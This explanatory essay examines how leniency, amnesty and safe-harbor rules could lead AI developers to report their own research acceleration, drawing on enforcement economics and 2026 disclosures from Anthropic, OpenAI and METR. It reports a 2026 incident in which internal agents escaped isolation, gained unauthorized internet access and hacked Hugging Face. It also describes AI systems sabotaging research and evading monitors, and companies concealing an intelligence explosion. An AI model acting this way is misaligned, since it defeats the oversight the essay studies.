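# Leniency, Amnesty and Safe Harbors for AI Developers That Report Their Own Acceleration

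## Why an AI developer might hide how fast its research is going

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those systems to help build their successors. Using AI to do parts of this work is called AI R&D automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research and development into four stages: generating and choosing research ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. A company can automate a small part of one stage, for instance by asking a chatbot for hypotheses, or give all four to teams of AI agents, which are programs that work through long tasks with little human direction.

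Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. Internal acceleration is an increase in the pace of a company's AI progress that comes from its own use of AI in research. Automation does not guarantee acceleration. For example, an engineer might spend two days of a five-day week writing code and three days deciding what to build, reviewing changes and waiting for results. If AI writes all the code instantly, the week's work still takes three days, so the engineer is only about 1.7 times as fast. If the company's experiments were already queuing for computing power, its research as a whole may not speed up at all.

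Something similar happens among software developers in general. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI brought large gains at the writing stage, but that human bottlenecks at later stages absorbed much of them. According to MIT Sloan's figures for the study, developers' coding activity rose by up to 180 percent but their releases by only 30 percent, and app downloads did not rise to match. These were mostly ordinary software projects, so the numbers do not carry over directly to AI laboratories. Still, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a similar problem at the company, where Claude models write more than 80 percent of the merged code and human review has become a new bottleneck.

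Even a good estimate of how much faster the staff work leaves the pace of progress uncertain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, works through an example in which AI help is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and that has not grown, so the paper raises the speedup to the power 0.55, which gives about 2.15. Better algorithms account for roughly two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so the overall pace rises to about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times. The exponent is a guess, and the paper treats 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too. Those values give overall speedups of about 1.3 and 2.1, so two honest companies with identical staff surveys could report quite different accelerations.

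### What outsiders can see

Very little of this is visible from outside. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, explains that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so substantial automation could take place without anyone outside knowing. The most informative figures, such as how a company divides its computing power between customers and its own research, are in the company's logs and accounts. Reporting laws have so far left most of this information undisclosed.

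Developers can use a model internally long before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found only a few dated examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 but did not open it to the public until early 2024. Public benchmarks don't show how much a model speeds up a company's research, because they only measure what it can do on a set task. When a Redwood Research author looked in April 2026 for direct public evidence of acceleration from Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, the company's survey of its own employees was almost the only evidence available.

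### Reasons to stay quiet

The secrecy value of acceleration is what a company gains by keeping it unknown to rivals, government and the public. Much of this value comes from competition. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Opinion was more divided on the narrower question of whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the others thought it would depend.

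Twelve interviewees mentioned competitive advantage, since a company that sells a system capable of research lets its competitors use it too. Ten mentioned computing power, which a company cannot use for customers and its own experiments at once; one of them supposed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1,000,000 in researchers' pay. Six mentioned the risk that others would copy or misuse a released system. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal networks and referrals, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each view is, though they give a fair idea of which reasons come up.

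A developer can withhold a model and still disclose how much it speeds up research. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 but published what its employees thought the model did for their output. Such disclosures could help competitors, though. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rival could learn that a new training run is under way, how the company allocates its computing power, and where in its workflow AI has proved useful. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal use might also push competitors to automate faster. Companies already withhold less sensitive figures for competitive reasons. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, Google withholds its computing figures because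 they "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". AI21 Labs, a smaller developer with a high score, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but stopped in 2025.

A developer may also hide its pace because it fears the government and the public. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that the leaders of a project close to AGI will dread a public backlash and privately worry that someone will shut them down or slow them. The paper defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The Manhattan Project is a loose precedent, since its leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding. Even when a shutdown is unlikely, a company that admits its agents run for long stretches with little human review invites a regulator's attention.

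Charnock and colleagues propose that a company publish summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators or auditors in a confidential report, which the recipient would not publish or share with competitors. They concede that this does nothing about a regulator who dislikes what the report contains. Confidentiality can therefore weaken the competitive motive for secrecy, but the motive that remains is largely fear of the regulator, which penalties and promises to waive them can change.

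Stricter rules can also give developers more reason to hide their progress. Anthropic, which favors having the option of a coordinated slowdown, points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever kept going while others paused could take the lead.

### Reasons to speak, and to overstate

Companies also have reasons to disclose their progress. Ten of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought the need for investment and revenue would push companies to release their systems. One, a startup founder, said the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which means managing investors' expectations and showing growth. Others mentioned a culture of boasting. Fast progress attracts recruits, and a firm that sells coding agents advertises them whenever it reveals that its own engineers have stopped writing code. Disclosure can also serve political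 aims, as when Anthropic uses its internal figures to argue that governments and companies should prepare for AI systems that build their successors. A developer that describes its safeguards may win some trust from officials and a reputation for being better run than its competitors.

These incentives encourage companies to publish striking claims with little support. Redwood Research's author complained that Anthropic's survey, whose respondents estimated a gain of around four times, came with almost no detail about the question or how seriously the company took the answers. The author's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times. Some interviewees said that laboratories have reason to over-promise because they answer to investors and not to peer reviewers. Exaggeration also does harm beyond investors, because an employee's genuine alarm will sound like more marketing. It also complicates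 legal rewards for disclosure, because if the law rewards companies simply for reporting acceleration, some will report acceleration they do not have.

We also can't infer much from a developer's frankness today about how frank it will be later. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may eventually see that they could gain far more by using their best AI systems themselves than by selling access to AI systems. If they are right, customers and investors will give companies less reason to be frank just as acceleration becomes large enough to matter.

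### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

Most of the alarm about hidden acceleration concerns an extreme case, the intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues define as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. This loop speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The value of r depends on how the growth of the automated workforce compares with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, though for two of the three the range of uncertainty reaches below 1. At the average of those estimates, and with no shortage of computing power or data, progress would be ten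 times faster about 17 months after full automation. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

An AI Futures Project author argued in 2025 that a company could speed up its research a great deal without outsiders noticing. The author guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a capability first appearing inside a company and its announcement, and that leaders would try to lengthen the gap. Companies are tightening security and dividing staff into silos. Automation also means that fewer people need to take part, so fewer know about the work. AI workers do not change employers or talk to journalists, and the company can log everything they do and delete what they have stored. The author thought leaders would probably tell the White House, because a President who already knew the secret would treat a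 whistleblower as a traitor. Only a few dozen people would then be left to judge whether the most powerful systems in existence are safe.

Hiding acceleration would be difficult in practice. A company that raises billions every year has to show investors something, although it could sell weaker models derived from the one it keeps, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected. Huge data centers are hard to hide, but from the outside a building that serves customers looks the same as one that runs automated researchers. Three interviewees thought that departing employees, espionage and parallel discovery would defeat secrecy. Seventeen months is also much longer than companies are now thought to withhold a new capability, so the company would have to keep the secret through several rounds of product launches and staff departures. Hiding the first few months looks much easier, and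 that may be enough for a company trying to get ahead.

A more principled objection to openness is that it speeds up rivals. An AI Futures Project author once believed this and feared that whoever cut corners on safety would win the race. The author changed position after deciding that rivals already race about as hard as they can and that the Chinese government would find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project when Congress did not. Telling the public what a system can do also reveals far less than publishing its weights, the numbers that would let anyone run it. The claim that rivals are already racing that hard is a judgment unsupported by measurement, and Charnock and colleagues still count spurring competitors as a real drawback of public disclosure. The objection is much weaker against a confidential report.

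### What concealment puts at risk

Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that as people drop out of AI research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to catch faults, and that a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could corrupt the training of its successors. They cite a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorized internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack had a victim outside the company, but agents that misbehave within their own developer's research systems may have none, and then only the developer can report the misbehavior.

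Automating AI research does not necessarily weaken oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave fuller records than human researchers do and could free people to spend more time checking. But a developer that hides its pace removes the outside check, whether or not automation weakens its internal oversight.

The other danger is political. If a handful of people can direct a vast automated workforce, they make the decisions about dangerous capabilities, and Stix and colleagues fear that a company could accumulate enough power undetected to disrupt democratic institutions. This is speculative and depends heavily on an intelligence explosion happening. But 20 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set fixed limits,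 but almost all favored measures to increase transparency.

### The legal question

Governments can order companies to report, but an order is hard to enforce when only the company knows the facts. Authorities in other fields have dealt with the same problem by rewarding self-reports, in which a company or person discloses their own conduct before the authority knows of it. Leniency is a reduced or waived penalty for someone who reports an offense they took part in. Amnesty is forgiveness of past offenses, usually complete and often open only for a limited time. A safe harbor is a rule, set in advance, that protects conduct meeting stated conditions from a given liability.

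None of these fits AI acceleration neatly, if only because speeding up one's own research is not in itself an offense to forgive. The question is which rules would make a purely self-interested company better off telling the truth than keeping quiet or exaggerating, and which would do the same for an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or executive who knows what the company has not disclosed.

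## When reporting pays better than silence: the basic calculation

A purely self-interested company will report its own conduct when it expects reporting to cost less than silence. Economists have studied this choice mainly for polluters and ordinary offenders. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a simple model of it. An authority cannot watch everyone, so it examines people at random and makes those who committed a harmful act pay a sanction. Anyone who reports the act beforehand pays a smaller sanction and avoids the examination.

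Suppose an environmental agency inspects one factory in ten and fines every illegal discharge it finds $50 million. A factory that discharges illegally and stays silent faces an expected sanction of $5 million, the fine times the chance of paying it. If the agency charges $5 million or slightly less to factories that report themselves, a guilty factory gains nothing by staying silent. In symbols, a violator reports if r ≤ ps, where r is the sanction for those who report, p is the chance of examination and s is the sanction for those who stay silent and fail the examination.

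The offer does not weaken deterrence. A factory that would save $8 million by discharging illegally would do so with or without the offer, and one that would save $3 million would comply either way. The $45 million discount does not lower the factory's expected fine, because a factory that stayed silent would have only a one-in-ten chance of paying the full amount.

Self-reporting makes enforcement cheaper, however. If 200 of 1,000 factories are guilty and the agency inspects one factory in ten at $100,000 each, it spends $10 million. Once the guilty report themselves, it needs to inspect only a tenth of the other 800, for $8 million. Every factory it then inspects is innocent, at least in the model, but the agency can't stop inspecting, because the guilty report themselves only for fear of an inspection.

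Self-reporting also removes risk. An owner who dislikes risk would rather pay $5 million for certain than face a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 million, and might even pay $6 million to avoid that chance. Kaplow and Shavell extend the argument to prison, which the law can threaten when an offender is too poor to pay a large enough fine. If the threat persuades the offender to report and pay, the authority gets the deterrent effect of prison with less imprisonment, or none.

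Cheaper inspections matter less for frontier AI, where an authority would have only a handful of companies to inspect and would mostly want the information itself. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, noting that early news of a toxic spill may make it easier to limit the damage. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* puts it at the center of a model of pollution reporting, in which disclosure has both direct and indirect benefits. A report of rapid acceleration is more like early news of a spill than a late confession, because officials could still act on it.

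### How large the discount has to be

A violator is willing to report if the discount is at least s(1 − p), where s is the full sanction and p is the chance of detection. An offender with a one-in-ten chance of detection needs a 90 percent discount, and one with an even chance needs 50 percent. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the reduction should be large for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and small for someone who waits until they have plenty. They thought actual reductions were often too small to make reporting worthwhile.

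They also give other explanations for silence. Some offenders underestimate the chance or size of the punishment. Others do not realize they have done anything reportable, like a firm that does not know one of its chemicals is on the regulated list. Still others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. AI developers could easily fall into the last two groups, because they may not know how much faster their research is going, and they know better than any regulator how little of it is visible from outside.

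The savings also depend on how the authority finds offenders. If the police know that a crime took place and are looking for the culprit, one confession ends the search. Confessions save almost nothing when officers stand at a roadside to catch bad drivers, because the officers have to be there anyway. Outsiders don't know when there is hidden acceleration to investigate, so an authority would have to inspect companies to find it, as the agency does in the factory example.

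### Offenders who cover their tracks

Kaplow and Shavell treat the chance of examination as the authority's choice, but offenders can often change their chance of detection. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a review of research on environmental enforcement, gives the example of American inspectors, who have to begin their work outside a firm's fence, using remote sensors, because the constitution protects the firm's privacy. Where the sensors become less accurate with distance, the firm can make itself harder to inspect by buying more land.

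Economists call this avoidance. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that because avoidance is costly, the highest possible fine is not always the best one. This qualifies Gary Becker's 1968 argument that the authority should catch few people and fine them heavily, since catching people costs money and fining them does not. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* lists other objections from the literature, including that offenders differ in wealth, that fines cost money to collect and that a punishment should reflect the severity of the offense.

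Avoidance can also make a higher fine less effective. Suppose the agency doubles its fine to $100 million and factories respond by hiding their discharges better. If the chance of detection falls from 10 to 6 percent, the expected sanction rises only from $5 million to $6 million. If it falls to 4 percent, the expected sanction drops to $4 million, so the higher fine deters less than the old one did.

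An offender who plans to report has no reason to hide the offense. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) adds this to the benefits of self-reporting that earlier work had identified. Offenders save what they would have spent on avoidance, and the government can sometimes deter offenses with less enforcement. The benefit could be large for AI, because the silos and deleted records a developer might use to hide its pace would also make it harder for its own staff to notice a misbehaving AI system.

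The same offer will not persuade every company to report, though. In Innes (2000), *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, offenders differ in their chance of being caught, and the best policy draws reports only from those whose chance is high enough. An AI developer with thousands of employees and a habit of leaks would therefore come forward before a small, tightly guarded one. Officials may most need to hear from the guarded company, so a steady flow of reports would not be good evidence that nobody is hiding anything.

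### Adding the value of secrecy

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender who reports faces only the reduced sanction. An AI developer that reports its acceleration may also lose some of the value of keeping it secret, because rivals learn from the report or officials slow the company down. The illustrative calculation below adds this loss, using hypothetical dollar amounts. It does not come from Kaplow and Shavell or the other economists.

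Let V be the secrecy value and p the chance that the authority detects the acceleration if the company stays silent. Let S be the sanction on a company that stays silent and is caught, R the sanction on a company that reports, and k the share of V that remains after a report. Assume for now that detection destroys all of V.

A company that reports ends up with kV − R. A silent company keeps V with probability 1 − p and pays S with probability p, so on average it ends up with (1 − p)V − pS. Reporting is at least as good as silence when

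kV − R ≥ (1 − p)V − pS

which rearranges to

pS ≥ R + (1 − p − k)V.

If V is zero, this is the Kaplow and Shavell rule. Otherwise, the expected sanction also has to cover the secrecy value the company expects to lose by reporting. The table uses a V of $10 billion and gives the smallest sanction that makes reporting worthwhile.

| Chance of detection (p) | Share of secrecy value that survives a report (k) | Sanction after reporting (R) | Smallest sufficient sanction for silence (S) |
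|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | $0 | $90 billion |
| 0.1 | 0 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.5 | 0 | $0 | $10 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $0 | $15 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | $0 | $10 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $0 | none needed |

If the chance of detection is 10 percent and reporting destroys all the value of secrecy, the sanction for getting caught must be $90 billion to make reporting worthwhile, even if companies that report are fully forgiven. Charging the company $1 billion for reporting raises the required sanction to $100 billion, so full forgiveness makes only a modest difference. Raising the chance of detection to 50 percent lowers the required sanction from $90 billion to $10 billion, as does keeping the report confidential enough to preserve 80 percent of the secrecy value. If at least 90 percent is preserved, the company prefers to report even without a sanction, because silence already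 carries a 10 percent risk of losing all of that value.

With the sanction fixed at $10 billion and the other values taken from the first row of the table, silence is worth $8 billion more to the company than a fully forgiven report. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the probability of detection reduces that gap by $2 billion, because the company becomes more likely both to lose the value of secrecy and to pay the sanction. Each ten-point increase in confidentiality reduces it by $1 billion. Forgiveness, the third lever, can't reduce it further because R is already zero.

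AI developers may often have little to be forgiven for, because speeding up one's own research is not an offense and the law may require only a report. Forgiveness matters more when the report would also reveal a serious breach of some other rule. If a silent company faces a 10 percent chance of detection and a $20 billion sanction, and reporting preserves 80 percent of the value, the company reports if it would have to pay up to $1 billion for the other breach, and stays silent if it would have to pay $5 billion.

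Confidentiality in this sense covers what the regulator does with the report as well as whether rivals see it. A regulator that responds by halting a training run reduces k just as a leak does. A promise not to act on a confidential report at all would push k close to 1 but make the report much less useful.

The required sanction also grows with the value of secrecy. If secrecy were worth $100 billion, the sanction in the first row of the table would have to be $900 billion. So, all else equal, companies would tend to report small matters and conceal large ones. The record of a US program for polluters is at least consistent with this. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the program were typically minor.

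### How well the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that the company knows p, but it won't. Authorities have little history of looking for hidden acceleration, so executives would have to guess, and optimistic ones would guess low. Official statistics are a poor guide even in better-established fields. Heyes cites a 1979 study by the US government's accounting office, which found that only 3 percent of the sites the Environmental Protection Agency had classed as meeting its air pollution standards actually met them. He adds that published compliance tends to rise when an agency inspects less. Insiders can also expose a violation. Members of a cartel fear that another member will confess first, and a company may fear that its own employees will report it.

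The calculation also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. A company that dislikes risk would report at a lower sanction. But an AI developer that thinks it must win a race or go under may stay silent even at a higher one, because if reporting means losing the race, a ruinous fine adds little to its losses.

A fine also can't exceed what the company is able to pay. If that is $30 billion, no law can make the $90 billion threat in the table credible. With a secrecy value of $10 billion and complete forgiveness, the authority then needs either a 25 percent chance of detection or a 10 percent chance and a report that preserves 60 percent of the value. Any penalty beyond the $30 billion limit has to take another form, such as a ban on operating or prison for executives.

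The weakest assumption is probably that detection destroys the whole secrecy value. A company benefits every month it keeps the secret, and an authority that finds out after a year can't take back the better models the company has already trained. If half the value survives detection, both of the $10 billion requirements in the table rise to $15 billion. Confiscating the gains would close this gap in principle, but would require measuring them first.

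Inspectors can also make mistakes. If they reach one company in five and recognize the acceleration half the time, the chance of detection is only 10 percent. Kaplow and Shavell show that such errors make enforcement more expensive with or without self-reporting, but increase the advantage of self-reporting, since the authority can skip an unreliable inspection when a company confesses. Accusing a company that told the truth is a more troubling error for AI, because two honest companies with identical staff surveys could report quite different speedups, as the Redwood Research example showed. A court would hesitate to impose a fine of tens of billions of dollars over a figure that honest people can get so wrong. Heyes regards the risk of punishing the innocent as one of the strongest arguments against setting penalties arbitrarily high.

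### The company that expects to escape punishment

A company that expects its research to accelerate enormously may not take the threat of a sanction seriously. Its leaders might believe that by the time anyone finds out, their systems will be so far ahead that the government depends on them or cannot act against the company. In that case, detection would lead to neither the fine nor the loss of the secret.

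Let e be the company's own estimate of the chance that its lead will protect it in this way. Only detections that lead to a sanction count, so p falls to p(1 − e). In the first row of the table, the required sanction of $90 billion rises to $190 billion if e is one half and to $990 billion if e is 0.9. If the company is certain that it will escape, it expects to keep V by staying silent and kV − R by reporting, so no finite sanction can make reporting pay better if reporting costs it anything at all.

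The belief can have this effect even if it is false. It would probably be false in most circumstances, because a company still needs data centers, electricity and staff that a government can reach, and its executives can go to prison. It becomes plausible only in something like the intelligence explosion described in the previous section, which may never happen. But the companies closest to one would have the largest secrecy value and the best reason to think themselves untouchable, so the threat of a fine would be weakest when the information mattered most.

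Raising the fine does not help here. The law can do more by requiring reports early, while secrecy is still of modest value and no company can reasonably expect to get beyond the state's reach. Regular reports would also make a sudden silence conspicuous. The law can make reporting nearly harmless to the company, although an authority able to stop a dangerous project can't credibly promise that a report will have no consequences. It can also encourage insiders to report, since they collect only part of the company's gain and may doubt that its lead will protect them personally.

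### When leniency is too generous

An agency can also forgive too much. This creates moral hazard, in which protection from the consequences of an act encourages people to commit it. In the factory example, the factory that stood to gain $3 million by discharging complied because it faced an expected sanction of $5 million. If the agency lets factories settle for $1 million by reporting, this factory will discharge, report and keep $2 million. Under a permanent promise of full amnesty, every factory with anything to gain would discharge and report, so the agency would know about every discharge but there would be more of them. A surprise amnesty for past offenses avoids this unless people come to expect another one.

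In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best sanction for a reporter equals the expected sanction for silence, which makes reporting worthwhile without weakening deterrence. If secrecy also has value, the equivalent sanction is R = pS − (1 − p − k)V. If the chance of detection (p) is 50 percent, the sanction for silence (S) and the value of the secret (V) are each $10 billion, and 80 percent of that value (k) survives a report, a company will pay up to $8 billion to report. Forgiving the whole sanction would then give up $8 billion without bringing any additional report. If R is negative, the company will report only if the authority pays it to. Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for telling the truth could improve on penalties alone in their model, though they regarded such rewards as contrary to actual practice.

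The effect of leniency for AI developers depends on whether it covers late reporting or the conduct that a report reveals. Forgiving a late report may encourage companies to delay. Suppose the $10 billion secret pays out evenly over two years, and a company that reports keeps 80 percent of whatever remains. A company that reports at once keeps $8 billion. One that waits a year keeps the first $5 billion and 80 percent of the second, or $9 billion, if nobody detects it in the meantime. A discount that shrinks with each month of delay would remove this advantage. Forgiving the conduct that a report reveals is riskier. If a company could skip required safeguards on its internal systems and then clear its liability by disclosing how fast those systems were working, the law would in effect let companies skip safeguards in exchange for disclosure. It seems safer to forgive the silence and leave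 liability for any harm in place.

### Half-truths and exaggeration

Acceleration is a matter of degree, so a company can also report some of it and hide the rest. Kaplow and Shavell address a similar problem in a second version of their model, which has several acts of increasing harm and requires people to say which one they committed. The authority most often examines people who admit to nothing, never examines those who admit to the worst act, and imposes its heaviest sanction for lying.

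For example, suppose the sanction is $2 million for admitting a minor offense, $5 million for admitting a serious one, and up to $50 million in total for lying. Under their formula, the authority examines 10 percent of those who admit nothing and about 6 percent of those who admit the minor offense. A serious offender then expects to pay $5 million whichever report it makes, so it has no reason to understate. The share of those admitting nothing that the authority must examine depends on the ratio of the highest sanction for honesty to the maximum for lying. If the sanction for admitting the serious offense were $10 million, the authority would have to examine 20 percent of them. Work by Livernois and McKenna, cited by Heyes, shows that raising pollution penalties can even increase pollution by interfering with firms' incentives to report honestly.

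The same scheme would handle exaggeration badly. In the model, nobody confesses to an act they did not commit, because confessing costs money. But if reporting is free and a dramatic figure pleases investors or officials, a company might report acceleration it does not have, and an authority that never examined the most serious reports would not find out. The authority would have to audit the largest claims as well as the smallest and penalize overstatement as well as understatement, which requires figures that an outsider can check.

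## What a truthful report of acceleration would contain

A law can reward truthful reports only if someone could show that a report was false. Nobody could disprove "AI has greatly sped up our research". But if a company says that AI led 26 percent of the work it sampled in August, and publishes its rules for rating the work, an auditor with the same records can rate the work again. A useful report would therefore consist mostly of records and definitions, plus the company's own estimate of its acceleration, with a range. The law could then punish false records without punishing honest estimates that turn out to be wrong.

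Companies and officials would first have to agree on what companies should report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues count AI's work as automation even if the research goes no faster. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts only uses that accelerate progress. A company could therefore be heavily automated by the first definition and arguably not at all by the second.

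### Six things a company could count

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how commercially sensitive each is. Six of the metrics cover most of what an authority would want to know.

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress itself. A company measures how much the computing a model needs to reach a fixed score has fallen in a year. If the same score takes half the computing, efficiency has doubled. But the metric doesn't measure the best score anyone can reach, so the computing needed to score 50 percent on a test could fall sharply while the record stays at 75 percent. It also doesn't distinguish AI's contribution from that of better data or larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale of training and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A company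 that trains bigger models can therefore appear to have better research. Chan and colleagues rate the figure's sensitivity as low to moderate, since leading companies may want to advertise it and lagging ones may not.

Staff surveys ask researchers how much faster they work with AI and how many hours it saves them on each kind of task. People may overrate a new tool and underrate one they are used to. They may also stop reporting gains on work that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. The results are not very sensitive, since rivals learn little from other people's opinions.

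Capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing. It should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do, but it can also rise when computing prices do. If a company spends $8 billion on research and development, $6 billion of it on computing, its capital share is 75 percent. If computing prices then rise by a third, the same computing costs $8 billion out of a new total of $10 billion, and the share rises to 80 percent with no new automation. Companies already keep these accounts for budgets and taxes, and Chan and colleagues rate the figure as moderately sensitive.

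The distribution of compute shows how much goes to training, experiments, customers and the AI systems that work for the company's own staff. A shift from customers toward internal use suggests more automation, but weak sales would produce the same shift. Companies may also sort the same activity into different categories. The figures are highly sensitive because they reveal both a company's resources and how productively it uses them.

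The remaining two metrics concern human control. For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power among teams, a company would ask its researchers whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The answers are subjective, researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and the company decides which decisions count as high-stakes. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it reveals the company's strategy.

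Subversion incidents are attempts by AI systems to undermine the company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehavior. A company would record the number of incidents, how severe they were, how it caught each one, and whether the system appeared to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. The count rises when monitoring improves and falls when the systems get better at evading it, so a law that rewarded low counts would encourage companies to monitor less. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of this information as moderate to high.

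Of the six kinds of evidence, staff surveys are the easiest to publish but among the weakest. Companies are most reluctant to share their compute records, which an auditor can check. If reporting is public and voluntary, outsiders will probably get more surveys than compute records.

### What companies published in 2026

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate computing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level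 prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic also reported that its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August. Some of the blocked decisions may have been honest mistakes, so this is not a count of subversion incidents. Anthropic's compute figures cover one week in July, when safety work took about 6 percent of the computing used for AI research.

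The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labor. They succeeded more often in July than in January, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI gave no figure for its overall acceleration and warned that progress would probably not keep up with these figures.

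Anthropic's estimates of its overall speedup rose during the year. In April it judged that it was far from doubling its pace. According to Redwood Research, the company thought that doubling its pace through staff productivity would take gains roughly ten times as large as it had observed. Redwood's author disagreed and guessed that staff would need to work only about five times as fast. By the autumn, the company's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, contained higher figures. The commentator thezvi reports them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

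The most independent figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speedup was 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty. METR's speedup estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

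### How the same company can look fast or slow

Anthropic's 26 percent can't be compared with anything OpenAI published. Anthropic rated pieces of work, while OpenAI counted the hours its agents ran, regardless of what they achieved. Both companies borrowed from Epoch AI, but OpenAI used Epoch's list of research activities to sort tokens, the units of text its agents produced. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of those tokens, which may mean that agents do little planning, or only that a plan is much shorter than a program. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure and manage projects as "researchers."

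Researchers outside the companies don't describe the figures consistently either. Chan, Winter and colleagues call Anthropic's AL4 work "autonomously completed", with high-level supervision, although Anthropic says none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

A company could change its reported figures substantially without lying. Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research work and that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. At least 64 percent was therefore at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. If a more generous rater moved a quarter of that work up one level, the 26 percent figure would rise to about 42 percent. A company that wanted a lower number could have a person approve each stage of a task, however briefly, and call the result close direction. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its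 AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard methodology and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Even an accurate estimate of AI's share of the work can mislead. A commenter on Redwood Research's post objected that such estimates don't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If agents produce thousands of charts that nobody would have bothered to make by hand, AI's share of the work goes up, but the research may be no faster.

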